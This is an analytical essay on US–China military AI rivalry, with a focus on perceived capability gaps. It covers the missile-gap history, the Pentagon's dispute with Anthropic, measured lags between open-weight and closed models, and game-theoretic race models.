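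The appropriators' doubts were about more than drones. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that shipbuilding, munitions and Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield, also depended on reconciliation. In October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the autonomous warfare command's start-up money was meant to come from reconciliation too. The command has a mission, a schedule and a project staff, but it may not have that start-up money.

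Independent testing, which might slow the growth of these programmes, has become weaker. Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's testing office from 126 to 30 in 2025, and government auditors found in June 2026 that the office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route for buying weapons. Testers sometimes have good reason to delay a weapon, as the V-22 crash showed. With fewer testers, new drones will reach the forces sooner, including some that don't work.

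### The order to remove Anthropic's software

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to give up Claude, one of the best AI systems it had. Claude's maker, Anthropic, held a contract worth up to $200 million, and the models were running on the Pentagon's secure networks. In February news reports revealed that American forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. In the dispute that followed, Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would not accept restrictions set by a company. The Pentagon ended the contract and moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, but a federal judge blocked the label in March.

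In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from the software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month the contractors heard that they could ignore the instruction for now.

Meanwhile the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Its senior officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Officials were also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior government official called giving up Mythos "unilateral disarmament".

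The episode closely fits Allison and Halperin's model. Hegseth's office wanted to establish that suppliers don't set conditions, the NSA wanted the tool its analysts relied on, and for several weeks the department had two policies. The episode fits poorly with the idea that companies steer the Pentagon, since a leading AI company lost a large contract in an argument over its terms. Fear of falling behind did not prevent the ban, but it was the NSA's best argument for an exception.

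Pentagon officials reject the suggestion that they are too slow. One pointed out that, with the ban on Anthropic in place, the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. That is extremely fast for the Pentagon, and it means the department could replace a supplier without giving up AI. Google, which had left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees objected to military work, was now one of the companies replacing Anthropic.

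## What happens when each side believes it is behind

The former official who called giving up Mythos "unilateral disarmament" was assuming that America's rivals had something comparable or soon would. That may be right, but officials in Washington cannot easily confirm it. Most statements about who leads in military AI are estimates, and a government can build up its arms in response to an estimate as readily as in response to a weapon it has seen.

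Suppose a government's analysts have to guess how advanced a rival's secret programme is. They tend to guess high, because overestimating the rival wastes money but underestimating it may help to lose a war. The government therefore starts a programme to catch up. The rival knows that it was never ahead, so it sees this programme as an attempt to gain the lead and starts a new one of its own. When the first government discovers the rival's new programme, the discovery seems to confirm its original estimate.

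A government can have reason to start a catch-up programme even if it thinks it is probably ahead. Suppose its analysts see a 20 percent chance that the rival has a dangerous lead. If the programme costs 1 unit and facing such a lead without it would mean a loss of 10, doing nothing has an expected loss of 2. That is more than the programme costs, so the government should build. The rival's analysts can reach the same answer in the same way. But the calculation leaves out how the other side will respond, and once both have built, neither may be any safer.

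The security dilemma is mostly about a rival's intentions, whereas a perceived gap is about its capabilities. The perceived-gap explanation therefore has its own prediction, that a build-up caused by a mistaken estimate should slow once the estimate is corrected.

### The missile gap

The best-known false gap began on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States. That month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs as early as 1959, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). In a national intelligence estimate of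 August 1958, US analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 within three years of fielding its first.

There was little evidence against these figures. Photographs from U-2 spy planes covered only part of the Soviet Union, so finding no missile bases in them proved little. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. By then American satellites had begun to send back film of much larger areas, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate sharply.

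The usual figure for the true Soviet force in 1961 is four ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. It comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who advised on nuclear planning at the time, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats it. The September 1961 estimate, since declassified, instead gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which would still have left the United States ahead.

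James Schlesinger, an analyst at the RAND research institute who later became defence secretary, thought American history had distorted the estimates. According to NIPP (2024), an American defence think tank, he described an "underlying Pearl Harbor complex" that drove the United States to close imaginary gaps in bombers as well as missiles. Analysts also wrongly assumed that Soviet planners valued the same weapons as they did, and reasoned that a command economy that wanted long-range missiles would have built a great many. Soviet planners thought first about war on their own continent, and they built hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could hit Europe.

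Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* also records that by mid-1946 American officials agreed that Soviet leaders believed in a historically destined conflict with the West. When analysts later failed to find a missile base, this view made them more likely to think it was hidden than that it didn't exist.

The correction did not stop the American programme. Kennedy had asked for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs in March 1961, before the estimate fell. By 1965, the United States had over 1,000 ICBMs, according to figures used by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The new estimate may have restrained the build-up, since the Air Force wanted several thousand Minutemen and McNamara held it to 1,000. But if the United States had been reacting only to a perceived gap, it would have had little reason to multiply its force by 25 after learning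 that it was ahead.

McNamara explained in his September 1967 speech on missile defense that he had been planning against the force the Soviet Union might build. He conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. Counting a rival's existing missiles can't correct a forecast of how many it will build. By then, the American missiles also had factories producing them and bases housing them, and bureaucratic momentum explains their survival better than the original mistake does.

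The Soviet Union meanwhile had a real gap to close. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that it knew how far ahead the United States was. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the following year, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. His successors built enough ICBMs to pass the United States in number around 1970.

The race for the atomic bomb began with a similar mistake, a worst-case estimate that proved wrong. The scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared a German one, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. Albert Einstein later told Newsweek that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the scientists were still right to go ahead, given how little they could know in 1942.

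### Shanahan's warning

AI is easier to misjudge than missiles, which satellites can at least photograph. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has argued that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that rivals may then spend heavily trying to copy a capability nobody has. Khrushchev bluffed in a similar way when he claimed that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages.

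Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led both Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned of the same danger. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, a statement to senators, Shanahan (2023) described exaggerated claims and real uncertainty about other countries' military AI as "fueling a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". Leaders in each country were convinced that the other was moving fast, and he feared that both would rush untested systems into service.

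The officer rejected the idea that the United States had "lost" to China, because in his experience the PLA had as much trouble as the Pentagon in getting AI beyond small projects. He wanted the intelligence agencies to keep an up-to-date comparison of the two countries' technology, money, organisation and ways of fighting, and he wanted the two countries' defence officials to talk to each other. Although he thought the fear of falling behind was exaggerated, he supported the spending it was producing. He urged the Pentagon to make bigger bets on AI and told the senators that the country "cannot afford to slow down".

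### How both sides can be behind at once

Two runners can't both be behind, but the United States and China can both honestly think they are, because they can count different things.

The United States has a wide lead over China in AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese planner who starts from that figure will feel far behind. An American planner who counts small drones will feel behind too, because Chinese factories make most of the world's commercial drones and could switch to making military models.

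Either side can believe it is behind on data. Americans have often credited China with an advantage because it has 1.4 billion people and a state that can demand their records. Chinese officers have more reason to envy the Pentagon's data, since target-recognition programs learn from battlefield video and the PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979. When judging who is adopting AI faster, each side tends to compare its own daily frustrations with the other's plans or deployments. Americans see China's national strategy and military-civil fusion, while Chinese writers see Maven being used in real wars.

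Several of these beliefs are accurate by the measure chosen, but a government errs when it treats one measure as the overall balance.

### American fears

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission and Robert Work was vice-chairman. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* lists stronger American claims from 2019 to 2021 that China was winning or had already won, including one from the Pentagon's former software chief.

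Chatbots released over the next few years reversed the mood until DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025. Within days, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one trading session, and President Trump called the model a wake-up call. A similar but smaller reaction followed in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled a very large model called Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

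Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Judging by its models, China appeared to be catching up that week, but its shortage of chips was a reason it might not.

Warnings can also become stronger when the press reports them. In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, spoke about AI at an event in Washington. The headline of *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, attributes to the Pentagon the view that China could overtake the United States in the AI race. In the remarks the agency quotes, Michael said that American military and economic superiority would be at risk if the United States did not lead in this field, but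 he did not estimate whether it would fall behind. Readers in Moscow or Beijing would have come away with the stronger claim in the headline.

An article in The Wire China argues that China does not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Some Americans nevertheless fear losing such a race, and Washington think tanks have called for a Manhattan Project to get there first.

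### Chinese fears

AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and the Third Offset strategy alarmed Chinese officers much as Sputnik had alarmed Americans. The Chinese articles reviewed in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* describe AI as advancing quickly in Chinese society but "relatively lagging behind" in the armed forces. Two authors writing in 2017 even put China behind Israel and Russia in the practical military use of AI.

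ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a second shock of this kind. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that the chatbot made Chinese observers anxious about losing ground to the United States and about the survival of their own political system. Americans have seldom had the second fear about Chinese software. A chatbot trained on the open internet might give Chinese users information that the Party wants to keep from them. Beijing therefore regulated generative AI while pushing Chinese companies to advance. According to Zeng, DeepSeek's success then caused similar anxiety in the United States.

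Falling behind was thus partly a domestic danger for the leadership. *A Reshaped World?*, a translated article by scholars at Huaqiao University, similarly ties leadership in AI to control of information as well as to productivity and the power to set standards. If China's leaders build up because they fear for the regime, Washington will see a bid for primacy, and better information about American weapons would not ease that fear.

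*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest study of Chinese doubts about the PLA itself. Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of those, and defence industry engineers or researchers wrote 16.

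The 59 articles were generally enthusiastic about AI, which one prominent general, Liu Guozhi, had called a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But many expressed concern that the PLA was still behind the American military. They cited problems with collecting and managing military data, building good sensors, keeping communications working under attack, and testing systems well enough to trust them. The Pentagon has several of the same problems.

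The method makes this picture look somewhat gloomier than a random sample would. Bresnick chose articles because they discussed obstacles, and he counted an author's recommendation of a technology as a sign of a perceived weakness. He had a fair reason to do so, since openly criticising the PLA can damage a Chinese expert's career. His articles also come from the same Chinese database as the 140 in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, and the two collections overlap in time, so their findings aren't independent. Both collections stop at the end of 2022, before DeepSeek.

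Some of the doubts match what outsiders see. In a later article, *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick adds that China still depends on foreign chips, that the PLA may lack people with the right skills, and that its habit of deciding everything at the top may limit the use of AI tools meant to help officers decide.

### What the measurements show

Nobody publishes a measurement of the gap in military AI. The closest substitute is a comparison of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with "closed" models, which their makers keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the AI gap between the two countries.

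*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day when a public closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, though other estimates of the gap are larger.

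| What the tests measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General ability, average from January 2026, published in May (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Nine public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Eight private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

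*How far behind are open models?* found a larger lag on tests whose questions are secret, which suggests that open-weight models do better on tests their developers can prepare for. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag is also smaller than its estimate for cybersecurity, which Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Hacking is closer to military work than most of what a general index measures, so the cybersecurity lag is probably more relevant.

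These figures also depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later only because more time had passed.

The Chinese models that caused alarm in 2025 and 2026 had not overtaken the best American ones. DeepSeek's reasoning model was 130 days behind when it frightened investors, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. But a measured lag of three or four months is small, and Americans who thought China was years behind were also wrong. Among open-weight models, China is ahead. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months.

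The substitute misses a lot because both countries have models that the public can't test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. In the Cipher Brief article *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez, a security specialist at TrustedSec, says that China's unreleased models could make the real gap smaller or larger than it looks.

### From a good model to a capable army

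The same article argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Suppose one country's laboratories are three months ahead, but its army needs three years to put a model to use while the rival's army needs two. The rival will field software of the same quality nine months earlier.

The delay comes from the work needed to put a model into use. Militaries have to connect it to secure networks and to sensors that still work under enemy jamming, and officers have to learn when to trust it. A better chatbot would have done little to help Replicator's late drones. Small drones can't carry the computers that run the largest models. The programs that steer them to targets are usually far smaller, and no general index measures those programs.

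Being behind can also matter less than it seems. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, the Chinese model that was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. An army may not need the best model to break into an unprotected network.

The computing gap may matter more in a war than the gap in scores. Moonshot's trouble serving its customers suggests that a country can have an excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for everyone who needs it. It is hard to say how badly such a shortage would constrain the PLA, because it could take chips from civilian users in a war.

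### Gap claims and budgets

Sceptics reply that officials talk about gaps to win money, as they do with any other threat. The missile gap fits this rather well. The Air Force, which would own most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower ones and lost the argument. The American commission of 2021 likewise paired its warning with a call for the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research.

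But the Air Force held its estimate in private as well as in public, which suggests that many officers believed it. Self-interest and belief are hard to separate here because secrecy leaves so much uncertain that people can favour the interpretation that suits them without lying. Chinese writers who work for defence companies have the same incentive. A Chinese officer who lists the PLA's weaknesses takes a risk, though, so those admissions deserve more weight than an American official's warning before a budget vote.

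A claim made to win funding can also cause real fear in the other country. Chinese analysts read American reports and can't easily tell whether one describes an actual plan or was written only to win funding. If Congress approves the money, the plan goes ahead even if its author didn't believe the claim.

### When the gap is real

A more serious objection is that some gaps are real, and a country that dismisses them may suffer serious harm. The Soviet Union did reach orbit first. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that after the missile gap, through much of the 1960s, American estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy were repeatedly too low. Analysts recently embarrassed by an exaggeration may overcorrect, so a bias towards the worst case can reverse.

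The most dangerous real gap in AI would be one that threatened a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could let one side disarm the other. A three-month lag in chatbot scores is far smaller than such a lead, but scores would be a poor warning of one because the decisive system would probably be secret.

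China's shortage of advanced chips is also real, and American policy is designed to maintain it. Correcting perceptions can't end this kind of competition, because Beijing already understands its position in chips quite well, and a better understanding would give it a stronger reason to make more of its own.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

Shanahan's remedy was to learn more about the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested that idea with a mathematical model and found that better information can make a race safer or riskier, depending on how much a small lead is worth.

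In the model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins without one, where *η* measures the enmity between them.

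In the model, the state with the better performance is more likely to win, but not certain to. If it leads by *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *m* is a number called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, that probability is about 52 percent when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6 and 99 percent when *m* is 50.

Information matters because it tells each state how large the gap in capability is. If they learn that the gap is large, the leader can be careful and still win, and the laggard gains little by cutting corners. If they learn that it is small, each can win by being slightly more reckless than the other. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by enmity (*η*), up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero with a gap of 0.9, 50 percent with a gap of 0.45, and 90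 percent with a gap of 0.09.

When decisiveness is low, the calming effect is stronger, and a race is safer when both states can see each other's capability than when each knows only its own. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, open information is more dangerous. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes when *m* is about 6. Oddly, states in the model that don't know even their own capability never run more risk than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

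Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile gap, in which the United States raced because it wrongly thought it was far behind. The example fits their model only loosely, because the model assumes that each state knows the range in which its rival's capability falls, whereas the Air Force greatly overestimated Soviet capability. The model also doesn't explain why the United States kept building missiles after 1961. Sputnik better illustrates the opposite danger, that of openness. Its public launch showed that the two countries were close in capability, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

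Hostility can also affect whether a laggard waits to deploy a technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up with the leader. The United States and China may be too hostile to count on the laggard waiting.

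Decisiveness is probably low for the military AI that the two countries are fielding now. A few months' lead in software seldom decides anything when armies need years to put it to use, so Shanahan's comparisons should make the competition safer, particularly if they show that both armies are struggling. Superintelligence could be different. People who think that the first to build it will win everything are assuming a very high *m*, and on their view a public table showing the two countries three months apart would be among the most dangerous information to publish.

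*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would give up a dangerous technology if, and only if, their rivals did too. When they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds on, hoping the others will quit first. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival had stopped would help in that situation, even where published test scores would make the race worse.

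## What the official strategies of both countries say about their reasons

Since 2014, U.S. and Chinese officials have explained in several documents why they are building military AI. They sometimes cite the rival's actions, which fits the security dilemma, and sometimes warn of falling behind, which fits a perceived technological gap. They also set goals they could hold even if the rival did nothing, such as saving money or having the world's best army. Some passages mainly request funds or claim authority for the office that wrote them, which is consistent with bureaucratic momentum.

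### The Third Offset

On 15 November 2014, US defence secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative, soon better known as the Third Offset. Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014) lists the reasons he gave: the rise of China and Russia, continuing budget uncertainty, and the Pentagon's need for help from private companies to keep up with technology.

Robert Work, his deputy, explained the name two months later in a speech transcribed in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015). An offset uses an American advantage in one area to make up for an enemy's strength in another. In the 1950s President Eisenhower estimated that NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones. The West couldn't afford that many, so he relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union responded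 by building up its own nuclear forces, and in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons that almost never missed. Soviet observers monitored a successful test in New Mexico in 1982, and within two years their general staff had concluded that such weapons could be as destructive as tactical nuclear ones.

By 2015 Work thought this second advantage was shrinking too. Rivals had studied how Americans fought and had built missiles, cyber weapons and jamming equipment to counter it. China's defence budget had grown by double digits in nearly every year of the previous decade. Work also accused some competitors of stealing American designs to save on research costs. He didn't expect another advantage to last for decades, partly because robotics and advanced computing now came from commercial companies.

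AI had only a small place in the Third Offset at first. Hagel had mentioned robotics, big data and autonomous systems, but Work's list of promising investments in January 2015 ranged from unmanned submarines and sea mines to rail guns and lasers. *DoD Extends Technological, Operational Edge Into the Future* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that "learning systems" headed the list he gave that December. By May 2016, he described the strategy as a bet that advances in AI and autonomy would let people and machines fight together, according to *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (DSIAC, 2016). The Pentagon was thus worried about losing its lead about a year before it settled on AI as the way to keep that lead.

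The initiative also served the Pentagon's own interests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative* quotes Hagel's promise that it would "shape our programs, plans, and budgets" and his expectation that its effect on the budget would grow. In his January speech, five days before the Pentagon sent Congress its budget request, Work warned against automatic spending cuts. FitzGerald and Brimley (2014), in *The New DOD Offset Strategy*, wrote that the initiative had been in preparation since the Senate confirmed Work as deputy secretary. They worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Work had run until his confirmation.

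### China's plan of 2017 and the Pentagon's strategy of 2018

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, published in July 2017 by China's cabinet, the State Council, is mostly about the economy. It sets targets for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, when China is to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. It also proposes uses for AI in farming, courts, hospitals and elderly care. One short section, on moving technology between civilian and military laboratories, calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

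The State Council did give a competitive reason, writing that the "major developed countries" were all adopting AI strategies to strengthen their economies and protect their security, and that China had to seize the initiative. It didn't single out the United States in that passage. The White House had published a national plan for AI research nine months earlier, which is at least as likely to have been a model for China's strategy as a Pentagon programme. The State Council also conceded that China still trailed the developed countries in areas including basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips.

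Much of this was already under way. In May 2016 the Chinese government had issued a three-year AI plan, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Its stated aim was to find new sources of economic growth. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, so officials were partly catching up with the private sector.

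American officials took China's 2017 AI plan as a challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, written for members of Congress, opens with the plan. It then cites Vladimir Putin's remark, less than two months after the plan's release, that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and the US National Defense Strategy of January 2018, which named AI as a key technology.

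The US Department of Defense released a summary of its 2018 AI strategy in February 2019. It cited the rival's behaviour as a reason more plainly than the State Council had, warning that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI and that this threatened to erode American advantages. Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, interpreted the strategy as resting on a belief that rivals were speeding ahead and that the United States had to redouble its efforts to keep up.

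Most of the uses the Pentagon then described, such as software to manage stocks of spare parts and take over tedious office work, would have been worth having even without a rival, as would the early projects of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Pentagon also gave two full pages to the centre, whose first projects were to "demonstrate value and spur momentum". That aim fits the bureaucratic explanation closely, though any sensible new office tries to show early results.

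### Intelligentised warfare

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages according to the technology that matters most. Mechanised warfare relies on the engines and armour of tanks, ships and aircraft. In "informationised" warfare, sensors and communications networks link those machines so that they can find targets and strike them precisely. In "intelligentised" warfare, AI takes over much of the work of interpreting sensor data, choosing what to do and steering weapons. The advantage should then go to the side whose people and machines make better and faster decisions.

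*China's National Defense in the New Era*, the 2019 defence white paper from China's State Council Information Office, said that war was moving towards its informationised form and that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The previous white paper, from 2015, had already described weapons as becoming more intelligent and unmanned, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* points out. The 2019 paper added the claim that AI would change the form of war itself, and not just the weapons. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, read the phrase about intelligent warfare as a hint that the PLA now had a new kind of war in mind.

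In 2019 the PLA was not close to fighting such a war. According to the white paper, it had yet to finish mechanising and urgently needed better networks. China expected to largely complete mechanisation in 2020, modernise its armed forces by 2035 and have "world-class" forces by the middle of the century. In the five-year plan adopted in 2021, Beijing told the PLA to pursue mechanisation, informationisation and intelligentisation together, so the PLA can start on intelligentisation before it has finished mechanising.

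"Intelligentisation" is also used outside the military in China. In 2017 the State Council described the whole economy as moving from digitisation and networking to intelligentisation, and applied the word to factories, courts and sewers. The PLA's doctrine follows the same sequence. This suggests that Chinese officers took at least part of the idea from a national modernisation programme rather than from studying the Americans.

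China's 2019 defence white paper accuses the United States of provoking competition between major countries and seeking "absolute military superiority". It lists nuclear, space, cyber and missile-defence forces among the capabilities Washington is building up, but introduces AI separately, as part of a worldwide technological and industrial revolution. In the same passage, it warns that China risks technological surprise and a widening "generation gap", and that the PLA is still far behind the leading militaries. It calls supporters of Taiwan's independence the gravest immediate threat to peace in the Taiwan Strait.

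### Dominance as a goal

By 2025 the American texts were more openly about supremacy. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. The White House wanted the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep the country's "global military preeminence". It complained that American energy capacity had stagnated while China rapidly expanded its power grid, and it proposed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and tighten export controls.

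The plan also proposes that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in their security services. Jack Shanahan had asked the Senate for something very similar two years earlier, hoping to calm exaggerated fears.

The military AI strategy followed six months later. The Pentagon issued it on 9 January 2026 as one of three memos, three days before Hegseth gave a speech on the same subject, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth's memo uses the word "race" repeatedly and "arms race" once, but never mentions China or any other foreign country.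 In his account, the pace of innovation in America's private sector fuels the race. He also believed that the United States was ahead, with better models, more computing power and two decades of combat data that no other military could match.

Hegseth still wanted to move faster, and ordered that new commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He told subordinates to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He also ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's attempt to rule out certain uses directly conflicted with that order, and the company lost its contract the following month as a result.

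The memo also let the Pentagon's chief AI office demand data from the rest of the department, and anyone who refused had a week to justify it. The office's figures on how much people used each AI system would help decide which systems got money. Military exercises that made no serious use of AI faced a funding review. An organisation whose budget depends on using AI will probably use more of it, whether or not China does.

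### The reasons side by side

The table sorts short quotations from the main texts by the kind of reason they give.

| Text | The rival's actions | Fear of falling behind | Goals held regardless | Interests of the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset speeches, 2014–15 (Air & Space Forces Magazine; Work and Palomeros) | China's budget has "double-digit growth nearly every year" | "the margin is steadily eroding" | "sustain and advance America's military dominance" | "shape our programs, plans, and budgets" |
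| China's State Council, 2017 | developed countries "taking the development of AI as a major strategy" | "there is still a gap" | "a new engine of economic development" | "effectively maintaining social stability" |
| Department of Defense, 2018 | "making significant investments in AI for military purposes" | "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages" | "an efficient and streamlined organization" | the new AI centre is "the focal point" |
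| China's State Council Information Office, 2019 | "in pursuit of absolute military superiority" | "growing technological generation gap" | "world-class forces by the mid-21st century" | "regular increases in military salaries" |
| The White House, 2025 | "China has rapidly built out their grid" | "ours to seize, or to lose" | "global dominance in artificial intelligence" | "President Trump took decisive steps" |
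| Department of War, 2026 | none; no rival country named | "the risks of not moving fast enough" | "more lethal and efficient" | "financial resources provided by Congress" |

Dominance is listed with the goals held regardless of what the rival does because a government that wants to dominate will keep building even if its rival slows down. Chinese restraint would therefore not satisfy the aim the White House set out in 2025. Chinese planners who had complained in 2019 about the pursuit of absolute superiority could now read that aim in the White House's own words. Some of this sorting is debatable, and dominance could also go in the first column because it requires a rival to dominate.

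Every text expresses a fear of falling behind, including those written by people who thought their country was ahead. The Americans mostly feared losing their lead, while the Chinese mostly feared never catching up. This is decent evidence that perceived gaps matter to both governments, although such warnings also help to win budgets, as they did with the missile gap.

### Do the texts answer each other?

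In two documents, the governments say they are responding to each other. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy cites Chinese and Russian investment in military AI as a reason for its own. In its 2019 white paper, Beijing complained that Washington had changed its defence strategy and raised its spending, and The Soufan Center's *Beijing's Latest White Paper* (2019) interprets the document as a response to earlier American defence strategies. However, neither government cites the other's AI strategy as its reason, and only the American document responds specifically to AI.

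The order of publication is weak evidence that either government was responding to the other. Because both issue a major text every year or two, each text will follow one from the other side. The gaps are also long, with China's plan coming 32 months after Hagel's speech and the White House's plan eight years after China announced its aim to lead the world by 2030.

Many accounts of the competition nevertheless hold that the Third Offset turned the PLA towards intelligentised warfare. The Chinese articles reviewed in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* give this some support. So does the 2019 white paper, in which Beijing complained that the United States was seeking absolute superiority through "technological and institutional innovation". The wording seems to echo Work's speech, in which he said that new technology would need new forms of organisation and that the aim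 was "technological overmatch".

Pellerin reports that Work also wanted the Pentagon to demonstrate new capabilities, to deter rivals by showing them that an attack would probably fail, as Soviet generals had concluded after the 1982 test. But in Work's own history of the earlier offsets, rivals eventually copied the American advantage or found a way around it, and this time much of the technology was for sale. It is therefore not surprising that the PLA reacted.

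The argument is weakest in its claim that the Third Offset came first. China's Military Strategy, the white paper that mentions intelligent and unmanned weapons, appeared in May 2015, seven months before Work put learning systems at the top of his Third Offset list. The passage on these weapons may reflect Hagel's earlier speech, or it may mean little more than better-guided missiles. China's plans of 2016 and 2017 came out of economic policy, and the Pentagon played no part in the shock of AlphaGo.

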